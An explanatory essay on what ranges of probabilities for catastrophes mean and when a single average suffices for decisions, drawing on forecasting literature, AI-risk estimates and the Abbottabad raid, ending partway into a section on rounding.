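# Reporting ranges and distributions for probabilities of catastrophe

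## What a range of probabilities can mean

People who estimate the probability of a catastrophe, such as a reactor accident, runaway climate change or the loss of human control over artificial intelligence, often give a range instead of a single number. For example, they might say that "the probability of catastrophe is between 10 and 50 percent". Some add a curve that shows which values in the range they find more credible. Others, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), pair a likelihood with a separate rating of confidence.

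A range such as 10 to 50 percent can mean several things. An engineer might mean that a plant has a fixed failure rate, which she has measured badly. The chair of an expert panel might mean that the members disagree, each with a definite figure in mind. A minister might mean 10 percent if governments act and 50 percent if they do not. Different evidence would refute each of these claims, and only some of them justify treating one value in the range as more probable than another.

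### Two coins

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A *chance* is an objective probability, such as the bias of a coin, and a person may not know it. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), shows the difference by flipping a coin, peeking at it, covering it up and asking for the probability of heads. Most people hesitate and then say "50–50". The coin has already landed and nothing random remains, so their answer measures only their ignorance of the result.

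Credences also apply to claims that don't involve coins. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) imagine offering someone a choice between two bets with the same prize. One wins if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the other wins if a marble drawn from an urn of 30 red and 70 black marbles is red. A person who prefers the urn has a credence of at most 0.3 in the leader's fall. Their credence equals the share of red marbles at which they would no longer care which bet they took.

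The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. An observer knows that the first is fair and has seen about half of a hundred tosses land heads. The second has an unknown bias, and the observer has never seen it tossed. The observer has no reason to favour heads or tails on either coin, so if asked for a *point estimate*, a single number for an uncertain quantity, they will probably give 0.5 for both. The coins differ in the *distribution over the probability*, which is the set of weights, summing to one, that the observer puts on the possible chances of heads. Nearly all the weight is close to 0.5 for the tested coin, but it may be spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

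Multiply each possible value by its weight, add up the products, and the result is the *expected probability*:

expected probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The expected probability is 0.5 for both coins. The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle links this average to credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the principle in simplified form as C(A | ch(A) = x) = x, meaning that on the supposition that the chance of A is x, a reasonable initial credence in A is also x. A person's overall credence is the average of these conditional credences, weighted by how credible each supposition is, and that average is the expected probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two urns that look alike, one with 40 percent red marbles and one with 80 percent. Someone who picks an urn blindly and draws a marble should expect red with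 probability 60 percent.

The range from 10 to 50 percent can give different expected probabilities, depending on how its two ends are weighted. Equal weights give 30 percent. Putting nine-tenths of the weight on the lower end gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 percent, and putting nine-tenths on the upper end gives 46 percent.

### Seven readings

| Reading | What "between 10 and 50 percent" would mean |
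|---|---|
| Unknown chance | The event has one objective chance, and it lies somewhere from 10 to 50 percent |
| Spread across models | The lowest result from a group of models is 10 percent and the highest is 50 |
| Spread of opinion | The credences of a group of experts run from 10 to 50 percent |
| Expected revision | The speaker holds some figure now, perhaps 30 percent, and expects further study to move it to somewhere from 10 to 50 |
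| Credal set | The evidence permits every credence from 10 to 50 percent and favours none of them |
| Scenarios | The probability is 10 percent under one policy and 50 percent under another |
| Rounding or hedging | The speaker has a figure but knows it only roughly, or prefers not to give it |

### An unknown chance

A range for the untested coin is easy to interpret and check. The coin has a bias, and enough tosses will reveal it. If the share of heads settles near 70 percent, a range of 10 to 50 percent was wrong. The values inside the range can carry weights, and a record of past tosses is a good source for them.

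A catastrophe that can happen only once has no observable frequency. The simplest frequency theory defines the probability of an outcome as the fraction of actual trials in which it occurs, so a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted the consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for one person.

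A forecaster can estimate a probability from the frequency in a group of similar cases, called a *reference class*, but the estimate depends on the class chosen. The frequency of living to 80 differs between men and non-smokers, and a man who does not smoke belongs to both groups. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) review the classes that forecasters have tried for human extinction through AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. They find that none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They acknowledge that this problem differs only in degree from the one in ordinary forecasting, since no reference class is ever clearly the correct one.

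Some philosophers hold that a single event can have a chance without any frequency, because a chance is a *propensity*, a tendency of one particular situation to produce one particular result. Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test such a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought that chances strictly between 0 and 1 cannot exist in a deterministic world, while Barry Loewer replies that they can attach to the world's initial conditions. If Lewis is right and the world is deterministic, the chance of catastrophe is either 0 or 1, so "between 10 and 50 percent" is false as a statement about that chance, though it could still be a sound statement of somebody's credence.

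Spiegelhalter thinks that most probabilities do not estimate any true value. He makes exceptions for a few settings such as dice, lotteries and genetic inheritance, and leaves quantum physics aside. He still finds unknown chances useful because of a theorem that the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931. If a person's probability for a sequence of events does not depend on the order of the events, the person's credences are exactly as if they believed that each event has the same fixed chance and had a distribution over what that chance is. (Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*, objects to Spiegelhalter's "as if" and reads de Finetti as denying only that probability is an objective property of the world.) The theorem applies only to a sequence of events, which years of operation at similar reactors arguably provide but the extinction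 of humanity does not.

### Models that disagree and experts who disagree

Ranges can also come from calculations. Suppose an analyst models a catastrophe in two steps: somebody builds a dangerous machine, and then the safeguards fail. She knows neither probability, so she gives each a distribution. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies the two values and records the product. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the recorded products form a distribution for the probability of catastrophe.

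Drawing repeatedly from a model deals with *parameter uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model whose form the analyst takes as given. *Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the model has the right form. The model may leave out a step, or a route to disaster that skips its first step, and more draws from the same model won't reveal the omission. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong.

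Even good statistical intervals depend on a model's assumptions. Spiegelhalter gives the example of the British trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. For patients on ventilators, the 95 percent interval for the reduction in mortality was 19 to 49 percent. The calculation rests on two false assumptions, that patients are independent of one another and that everyone in a group has the same underlying probability of survival. The effect was strong enough that the conclusion still holds, but he would want a more marginal result to be reanalyzed under other assumptions.

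Analysts run several models and report the spread to get some view of structural uncertainty. Freitas-Groff (2023) did something similar with reference classes. He asked how far artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would come to control the resources humans now control. His starting estimates ranged from 5 to 60 percent depending on the reference class, with a mean of about 16 to 26 percent.

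A range of model results is wrong as a record of what the models produced only if somebody misstates the results. It fails as a guide to the event if the analyst has left out a reasonable model that gives a result outside the range, or if all the models share a mistake. If nine models out of ten give 10 percent, that result does not necessarily deserve nine-tenths of the weight, because the nine may use the same data and most of the same assumptions. Somebody has to judge how credible each model is before weighting the results, and any mean of them, including Freitas-Groff's, contains such a judgement.

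A range can also describe disagreement among people, which is separate from how unsure each person is. In spring 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In the accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser collect, the figures ran from 30 or 40 percent up to 95. The leader of the CIA team said 95 percent and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60, but no adviser needed to hold the whole range as a personal view. Conversely, ten experts may all say 30 percent on almost no evidence, and then their answers show no range even though each expert is very unsure.

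A range of expert opinion is wrong if it misreports what the experts think, so it matters whether its ends are the group's lowest and highest estimates or something narrower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, so about a quarter of them put it above 12 percent.

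A listener can weight the experts, by track record for instance, and take the average, but the averaged opinion can contain a correlation that none of the experts believes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who each regard events X and Y as independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their average for each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. But their own probabilities for both are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18.

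### A forecast of one's own opinion

Someone who says "between 10 and 50 percent" can also be predicting how her own estimate will change. For example, she may hold 30 percent today and think that a year of research will leave her somewhere between 10 and 50. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser call this responsiveness to new information. An estimate that new evidence or thought would hardly change has high *resilience*. Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish responsiveness from the range of reasonable opinion. In one of their examples, analysts may differ widely on whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, even though more study is unlikely to change their views soon enough to be useful.

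A range that forecasts a speaker's future credence needs a date and some idea of how much research will take place by then. A forecast of 10 to 50 percent is wrong if her credence is 70 percent on that date. She can also weight the possible future credences by how likely she thinks each one is. If she trusts her future self to learn from evidence, her current credence should equal their weighted average. For example, if she thinks she is equally likely to end at 10 or 50 percent, she should already be at 30 percent.

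### Sets without weights

Some philosophers represent a belief by a *credal set*, a set of probability functions with no weights on its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion and together represent one person's state of mind. The tested coin gets the set {0.5}, and the untested coin gets every value from 0 to 1.

One reason not to weight the probabilities in a range is that ignorance does not determine what the weights should be. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Even weights over side length give a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is half a foot or less. A cube of that size has a face area of at most 1/4 of a square foot and a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so even weights over area give 1/4, and even weights over volume give 1/8. Someone who knows nothing more about the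 factory has no reason to prefer one of these answers. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that declining to name a figure can express a "very clear and cool judgement" that any figure would be arbitrary.

Neither the occurrence nor the absence of the catastrophe would refute a credal set from 10 to 50 percent, because every value in the set allows for both. A critic has to argue from the evidence, for example by showing that it rules out the low values or that it supports 60 percent as well as it supports 50. Adding weights would turn the set into a distribution, which is a different kind of belief and has a single expected probability. A credal set lacks one, so people who hold credal sets need other rules for making decisions.

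In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) makes a related proposal to measure evidence directly. In Lohn's example, three faces of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank. Only one face certainly has a star, so the degree of Belief in a star is 1/6. Two faces certainly have none, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who goes by the share of stars among the visible faces would give a probability of 1/3. In these terms, a Belief in catastrophe of 10 percent and a Plausibility of 50 percent would mean that 10 percent of the support goes to catastrophe, 50 percent goes to no catastrophe, and 40 percent is ignorance and goes to neither. Lohn warns that treating the two figures as a floor and a ceiling for the probability can fail when the sources conflict.

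### Scenarios, rounding and hedging

When a range stands for different scenarios, each end is the probability under one of them. The probability might be 10 percent with an effective treaty and 50 percent without one. Either figure can be wrong separately, and the range can mislead if it leaves out a likely policy that would produce 70 percent. An outsider who thinks the treaty has a one-in-four chance of success can combine the figures as 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40 percent. But a government deciding whether to sign needs the two figures separately, because its decision partly determines which one applies.

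On the last reading, the speaker has a definite credence but has measured it poorly, and the range reflects that. A person who would bet as if the probability were 30 percent may say "10 to 50" because "30" alone sounds more exact than her thinking, or because she cannot tell by introspection whether her credence is nearer 20 or 40. Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complained that his Bayesian colleagues often confuse this with a credal set, in which there is no definite credence to measure.

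Motives can also affect the figures people report. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention the common suspicion that intelligence analysts hedge to escape blame for mistaken predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to scoring rules that penalize a forecast of zero without limit if the event then happens, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the upper end of her range. A rounded or hedged range is wrong if the speaker's own credence lies outside it. Offering the speaker a choice between betting on the event and betting on a draw from an urn could in principle reveal this. A listener may assign weights to the values inside the range, but these would be guesses about what the speaker thinks.

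## When one average probability is enough for a decision

President Obama had to act on a range of probabilities that Osama bin Laden was in Abbottabad. Most of his advisers' estimates were near 80 percent, but the lowest was 30 or 40 percent. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and he settled on odds of about 50/50.

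Accounts of the lowest estimate differ. The journalist Mark Bowden, who interviewed Obama for a book on the raid, put it at 20 percent in NPR's *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012). He said it came from a *red team*, a group of analysts assigned to challenge the CIA's findings. Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, recalls in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that the official in charge of the red team told Obama "anywhere between 60% and 40%". Obama's figure hardly varies between accounts. He told CBS (2011) a few days after the raid that it had been "a 55/45 situation", and the defense secretary, Robert Gates, remembers him calling it a "50/50 crapshoot", according to Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*.

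### Why a range implies a number

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that for someone choosing between courses of action, a range is logically no different from a single number. In their example, one urn has 40 percent red marbles and another has 80 percent, so a marble drawn from an urn picked at random has a 60 percent chance of being red. An analyst who finds 40 and 80 percent equally credible for bin Laden's presence should also answer 60. Answering 55 would give extra weight to the lower figure, and answering 65 to the higher one, which would contradict her view that they are equally credible. If she finds 80 percent twice as credible as 40, she should imagine two urns with 80 percent red marbles and one with 40, and answer 67.

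Such a contradiction can cost money. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper from the 1980s, notes that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone whose overall probability differs from the weighted average. Suppose the analyst thinks she is equally likely to have either urn but gives red only 50 percent. She will then make three trades that look fair to her:

- She sells, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if the marble is red.
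- She buys, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if the marble is red and comes from the 40 percent urn (0.5 × 0.4 × 100).
- She buys, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if the marble is red and comes from the 80 percent urn (0.5 × 0.8 × 100).

If the marble is red, she pays out $100 and collects $100, whichever urn it came from. If it is black, no ticket pays. She has spent $60 and received $50, so she loses $10 in every case.

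### The premises and the algebra

The argument that a range adds nothing to a decision needs four premises:

1. The event can happen only once, and nothing else at stake depends on the same unknown probability.
2. The decision maker chooses now and cannot wait to learn more.
3. She can put weights on the values inside the range.
4. Each outcome counts in proportion to its probability, so a 20 percent risk of a given loss is exactly twice as bad as a 10 percent risk. Decision theorists say that utility, their measure of how good or bad an outcome is, is linear in probability.

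Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens, and let the possible probabilities p₁ to pₙ have weights w₁ to wₙ. If the first value is correct, the expected loss is p₁L, and so on for the others. Weighting these losses and adding them up gives

expected loss = w₁p₁L + w₂p₂L + … + wₙpₙL = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) × L

The sum in brackets is the expected, or average, probability, so two distributions with the same average give the same expected loss, even if one is much wider than the other. Kyburg proves that, for any finite number of acts and outcomes, comparing the acts requires only the average probability of each outcome.

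Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 and a precaution costing 20 would remove the risk entirely. With the precaution, the loss is 20 for certain. Without it, the expected loss is 100 times the expected probability, so the precaution is worth buying if that probability is above 20 percent. A known probability of 30 percent and an even split between 10 and 50 percent both give an expected loss of 30, so both justify the precaution.

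The loss L can come outside the brackets only because it is the same for every value of p. Suppose instead that the model behind the 50 percent figure predicts a milder catastrophe, with a loss of 40, while the model behind the 10 percent figure predicts a loss of 100. With equal weights, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 15, so the precaution is not worth its cost of 20. Multiplying the average probability of 30 percent by the average loss of 70 gives 21, which would make the precaution seem worthwhile. Kyburg's method also handles this case, by treating the mild and the severe catastrophe as separate outcomes, each with its own average probability.

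Linearity in probability doesn't require losses to be proportional to deaths or dollars. A minister who thinks a million deaths are far more than ten times as bad as a hundred thousand can choose values of L that reflect this. This is also why Friedman and Zeckhauser would average probabilities but not outcomes. They think it is wrong to reduce a range of possible casualties, or of possible numbers of nuclear weapons in another country, to one figure.

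Friedman and Zeckhauser also object to adjusting a probability for the sake of caution. A cautious adviser would lower the probability that bin Laden is in the compound, to avoid a failed raid, but would raise the probability of a terrorist attack, to avoid being unprepared. The listener then can't tell how much of the figure reflects evidence and how much reflects worry. Friedman and Zeckhauser would instead account for caution in the values assigned to the outcomes. In the precaution example, a minister who dreads the catastrophe can count the loss as 200 instead of 100. She can then keep her estimate of the risk and should act if it is above 10 percent.

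### Earlier versions of the argument

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reached the same conclusion using the example of nuclear power plant failures. He calls the unknown probability a "definitive" number, one that a person would adopt as their probability if they knew it. He argues that anyone who has to decide without more information must use the mean of the distribution for this number. He warns against using the median, which some people had suggested. For example, if a probability of 10 percent gets 60 percent of the weight and a probability of 50 percent gets the other 40 percent, the median is 10 percent but the mean is 26 percent. Someone who used the median would wrongly reject the precaution.

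Howard also shows why the argument holds only for a single trial. In a series of n trials whose order doesn't matter, the probability of a given number of failures depends on the first n *moments* of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. With one trial, only the average of p matters, but with two, the average of p² also matters, and it depends on how spread out the distribution is.

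An earlier version of the argument appears in Savage (1972), *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage admits that people feel surer of some of their probabilities than of others and that his theory can't make this feeling precise. He considers giving probabilities to the probabilities themselves but rejects the idea, crediting the objection to Max Woodbury. If the probability of an event is itself uncertain, the event has a "composite" probability, which is the average, so the person is back to a single number. Adding more layers of probabilities still produces a single number. Suppose an analyst can't decide whether 10 percent is three times as credible as 50 percent or the other way round. The first view gives an average of 20 percent and the second gives 40 percent. If she finds the two views equally credible, her probability is 30 percent.

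Someone deciding on a single bet can average the possible objective chances, weighting each by her credence in it. Kyburg asks whether this is "mixing oil and water and calling it mayonnaise" and answers with the example of a die that may be loaded. Someone is deciding whether to bet at even money that the tenth roll will be a two. The bet depends only on that roll, so the long-run frequency of twos matters only as a guide to how strongly to expect a two on it. If she thinks the frequency is equally likely to be 1/6 or 1/2, she should expect a two with probability 1/3 and decline the bet.

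Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, another paper from the 1980s, adds that a rational person's bets on a single event can't reveal whether she has a distribution in mind or just its average. His example is a coin from a gambler's basement. It has an 80 percent chance of being fair, a 10 percent chance of being loaded to land heads 60 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance of being loaded to land heads 40 percent of the time. Someone might describe its probability of heads as "between 40 and 60 percent" but would still bet on the next toss as if the coin were fair.

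### What a bare range leaves out

If the average is all that matters, a range without weights can tell a decision maker less than a single number would. The range from 10 to 50 percent is compatible with either choice in the precaution example, even if all the weight is on its two ends:

| Weight on 10 percent | Weight on 50 percent | Expected probability | Expected loss without the precaution | Better choice |
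|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 1/10 | 14 percent | 14 | No precaution |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 20 percent | 20 | Equally good |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 30 percent | 30 | Precaution |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 40 percent | 40 | Precaution |

A minister can compare an estimate of 30 percent directly with the threshold for taking the precaution. If her adviser says only "10 to 50 percent", she has to guess how to weight the values in that range. A range is enough if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. For example, if the threshold is below 25 percent, a range from 25 to 50 percent favours the precaution under any weighting.

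Friedman and Zeckhauser advise using the midpoint of a range when there is no other information. By this rule, "50 to 70 percent" and "20 to 100 percent" both mean 60 percent. The midpoint is reasonable for these ranges, but much less so for small probabilities. They note that US intelligence reports use "remote" for anything from 0 to perhaps 10 percent, and that the midpoint, 5 percent, may grossly exaggerate a risk that the analyst thinks is one in a million. A lower limit above zero doesn't solve the problem. The midpoint of a range from 0.01 to 10 percent is about 5 percent, but spreading the weight evenly over orders of magnitude, with a third between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, a third between 0.1 and 1 percent, and a third between 1 and 10 percent, gives an average of about 1.4 percent. The range alone gives no reason to prefer one average over the other.

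Listeners may also focus on one end of a range. When McRaven heard the red team's range, he noticed the 40 percent and thought the mission was off. The midpoint was 50 percent, close to Obama's existing estimate.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think that Obama's 50/50 estimate was too low. The equally weighted average of the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is 69 percent, or 64 percent if the 40 is replaced with the 20 that Bowden reported. They suspect that Obama gave the low figures too much weight, or fell back on 50/50 as people often do when a question is complicated. They would have given the red team's estimate less weight than the others because the team had been told to be sceptical.

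However, the argument about averages shows only that a person who says 50 percent is committed to some set of weights, not that the figure is wrong. Someone weighing estimates of 40 and 80 percent would reach 50 by finding the lower one three times as credible, and Obama may have had reasons to distrust the higher estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention that some people thought the CIA team leader who said 95 percent had read the evidence too favourably. In any case, the higher average would not have changed the decision, because Obama judged the raid worth the risk at about even odds, and a greater chance of finding bin Laden could only have strengthened the case.

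Averaging opinions also assumes that the advisers have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 percent probability that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but an analyst who knew both facts would probably go above 40. If the two signs are independent apart from their link to an attack, Bayes' rule gives about 84 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want the analysts to share their evidence and agree on one figure before they brief the president, who is less able than they are to judge which of them is more credible.

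### Where defenders of ranges disagree

At Abbottabad the choice was close to "now or never". Nicholas Rasmussen, then on the National Security Council staff, recalls in the CTC Sentinel interview that the CIA's director expected to learn little more in the next few weeks. McRaven adds that the helicopters performed badly in heat, so missing the first half of May would have meant waiting about four months and risking a leak. Official guidance urges risk analysts to report how unsure they are of their probabilities, but *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) concludes that such reports are not worth producing when people must take final action on the information they already have.

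Friedman and Zeckhauser limit their claim to choices made "right now". Someone who could delay has a reason to want a range, because it matters how far new evidence might move the estimate. The premise that the event happens only once does not hold under repeated exposure, as when one unknown failure rate applies to many reactors. People who hold credal sets deny that they can weight the values in the range. Critics who think the model behind a range may be wrong accept weighting in principle, but would put some of the weight on values outside the range. People with *ambiguity aversion*, who prefer a known probability to an unknown one with the same average, reject the rule that outcomes count in proportion to their average probability.

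Even if all four premises are true, an analyst may need the full distributions to calculate the average probability, because multiplying a single best guess for each step towards a catastrophe may give the wrong answer.

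## How far new evidence could move an estimate

Two people may both put a risk at 30 percent but differ greatly in how much a test or study would change their estimates. A decision maker who can wait for the results needs to know how much they could change the estimate she has been given.

### Two estimates of 30 percent

Suppose two engineers each think that a safety valve has a 30 percent chance of failing when it is needed, but one has seen about ten tests of such valves and the other about a thousand. Statisticians often represent beliefs like these with a *beta distribution*, a curve that spreads weight over the probabilities from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). After new tests, each engineer adds one to a for every failure and one to b for every pass.

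| | Newcomer: Beta(3, 7) | Veteran: Beta(300, 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Middle 90 percent of the weight | about 10 to 55 percent | about 28 to 32 percent |
| Average after one more failure | 4/11, or 36.4 percent | 301/1001, or 30.1 percent |
| Average after one more pass | 3/11, or 27.3 percent | 300/1001, or 29.97 percent |

The veteran's estimate has more *resilience*, because further evidence would move it less. Lewis (2020) gives an example in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. He would put the chance that a tossed coin lands heads at 50 percent, and might also say 50 percent if asked whether it is before noon in a town he has never heard of. Thinking harder about the coin would hardly change his first estimate, but a few seconds on the internet would move the second close to 0 or 100 percent.

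Resilience also matters to a reader who has evidence of her own. Suppose an inspector has run ten separate tests, in which the valve failed six times. Adding her results to the newcomer's gives Beta(9, 11), with an average of 45 percent, while adding them to the veteran's gives Beta(306, 704), with an average of 30.3 percent. If an engineer reports only "30 percent," the inspector can't tell which of these answers is right.

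### Why expected revisions average out

Before the next test, the newcomer thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a failure, which would take her to 36.4 percent, and a 70 percent chance of a pass, which would take her to 27.3. The weighted average of these two future estimates is 0.3 × 4/11 + 0.7 × 3/11 = 0.3, which is her estimate today. The same holds for any claim A and any piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

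P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E)

The left side is a person's credence in A today. The right side is the average of the credences she will hold once she learns whether E is true, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. A range can therefore show the expected size of a revision but not its direction. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this to a share price. Investors who expect the price to rise will buy until today's price matches the one they expect.

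The rule applies to the average revision, so one direction can still be much more likely than the other. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's imaginary reports to President Obama, analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70 percent. They see a 75 percent chance that another month of work will raise this to 80, a 20 percent chance that it will lower it to 50, and a 5 percent chance that it will rule him out. A rise is three times as likely as a fall, but the average is still 70. Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe may similarly expect most years to pass quietly and lower the estimate a little, while a serious accident would raise it a lot.

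The claim also has to stay the same. Bin Laden might have noticed the surveillance and fled, so an analyst could reasonably think it less likely that he would be in Abbottabad next month than that he was there already. These are different claims, and the rule holds for each separately.

### What it is worth to learn more

The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision maker learns something first. In the earlier example, a catastrophe costs 100 and a precaution costing 20 removes the risk, so a minister should buy the precaution if the probability of catastrophe is above 20 percent.

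Suppose the probability is either 10 or 50 percent, and she finds the two equally credible. If she has to decide now, she uses the average of 30 percent and buys the precaution for 20. But suppose she could first learn from a study which value is correct. If it is 50 percent, she still buys the precaution for 20. If it is 10 percent, she skips it and faces an expected loss of 10. Her expected cost with the study, excluding its price, is therefore 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. That is 5 less than if she decides now, so the study is worth doing if its price and the harm from any delay total less than 5.

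If the probability is instead either 25 or 35 percent, the average is still 30 percent, but the study is worth nothing because she would buy the precaution whatever it found. Her cost would be 20 with or without the study.

A range therefore matters for waiting or research when the threshold for the decision lies inside it, but the study must also be good enough to carry her estimate across the threshold. Suppose the probability is 10 or 50 percent, and the study identifies the correct value only 80 percent of the time. If it points to 10 percent, her estimate falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 percent, and she narrowly prefers to go without the precaution. Her expected cost before the study is then 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 20 = 19, so the study is worth only 1. If the study is right 70 percent of the time, her estimate falls only to 22 percent after the same result. She would buy the precaution anyway,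 so the study is worthless, even though 20 percent lies between 10 and 50. She therefore needs the range of estimates she might hold after the study, which is narrower than the range of values the probability might have.

If both engineers use a 20 percent threshold for replacing the valve, six passes in a row would take the newcomer's estimate below it, to 3/16, or about 19 percent. The veteran would need 501. Further testing could easily change the newcomer's decision, but it is very unlikely to change the veteran's.

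Friedman and Zeckhauser's imaginary reports on Abbottabad show how much can depend on this. All three start from 70 percent:

| State of the investigation | Where the estimate may be in a month |
|---|---|
| Analysts have exhausted their sources | 60, 70 or 80 percent, each equally likely |
| Small shifts are likely | 0 (5 percent chance), 50 (20 percent) or 80 (75 percent) |
| Decisive evidence may arrive | 0 (15 percent chance), 70 (50 percent) or 100 (35 percent) |

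Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that Obama would have gained least from waiting if the analysts had exhausted their sources, and most if decisive evidence might arrive. They don't put a figure on the gain, because it depends on how he valued a successful or failed raid. Suppose he required at least a 50 percent chance that bin Laden was in the house, in line with the odds he accepted. If the analysts had exhausted their sources, nothing they could learn in a month would have stopped the raid. If small shifts in their estimate were likely, waiting would have had a 5 percent chance of preventing a raid on the wrong house. If decisive evidence might arrive, that chance would have been 15 percent. He would have had to weigh this against the growing danger that bin Laden would discover the surveillance.

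### An exact number with an expected revision

US intelligence analysts usually describe their confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on the scope and quality of their information. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that this doesn't help a president decide whether to wait for more evidence. They suggest that by April 2011, analysts may have had only low or medium confidence about whether Osama bin Laden was in Abbottabad, even though they had already tried almost every way to learn more. A president who heard "low confidence" might have waited for evidence that was unlikely to arrive.

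They would replace these labels with a statement of an estimate's *responsiveness*. Analysts would choose a period, such as a month or the time needed to finish a particular surveillance effort, and say how far their estimate could plausibly move in that time and why. The president would receive one probability and one such statement. The statement would also distinguish between two reports that mean the same to someone who must act immediately. "Between 0 and 100 percent" contains no information, so the listener may want to look for some, whereas "50 percent" may come from a careful weighing of evidence that is unlikely to change.

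Lewis makes a similar proposal for forecasts in general. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 should say so, however unsure they are, and not replace it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely". They should then say how far they expect the number to move. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that the United Nations declares a famine in South Sudan this year at 12 percent, and expect to move by 6 points after another five hours of work. Lewis also suggests a comparison with better forecasters. The same person could say they are 95 percent sure that the median estimate of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, would be between 0 and 45 percent. He recommends this comparison for questions where nobody will ever observe the right answer, such as what probability people should have given to Donald Trump's victory before the 2016 election.

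Friedman and Zeckhauser's version is more useful for deciding whether to wait, because it is tied to evidence that could arrive by a certain date. A forecaster who expects five hours of work to move the estimate by 6 points should probably do the work before reporting anything important. A guess about what superforecasters would say shows how unreliable the 12 percent is, but it helps in deciding whether to wait only if someone can ask them.

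One objection is that exact figures suggest expertise. Lewis accepts that "12 percent" may sound accurate to the nearest percent, which is far too strong a claim for an off-the-cuff figure. Readers of his essay argued that a stranger in a pub who hears that the chance of famine in Sudan is 12.4 percent will assume the speaker knows a lot about Sudan. Lewis answers that stating the expected revision corrects this impression better than rounding does, since "10 percent" can also be meant exactly and "roughly" leaves the margin unclear. He told his readers that people will fix on whatever number they hear, so it may as well be the most accurate one. He was also happy for speakers to say "roughly 12 percent" and to give only a vague idea of the size of the expected revision. This reply is convincing as long as the listener hears both the estimate and the expected revision, but the objection stands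 if a newspaper prints only the 12 percent.

Another objection is that the last digit of a guess is noise, so perhaps a charity shouldn't trust a calculation if its decision to fund famine prevention depends on whether the risk is 10 or 12 percent. Lewis thinks this confuses the accuracy of a number with the value of improving it. If the decision is that sensitive to a quick guess, the charity has a good reason to research the guess. If no research is possible, it should still use 12 percent, because rounding to 10 changes the estimate by a sixth for no reason. He doesn't think every estimate needs this much care, and accepts that a person going into town can say they will be back in a quarter of an hour.

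### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured whether rounding makes forecasts worse, using data from the Good Judgment Project, which entered volunteers in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The paper analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

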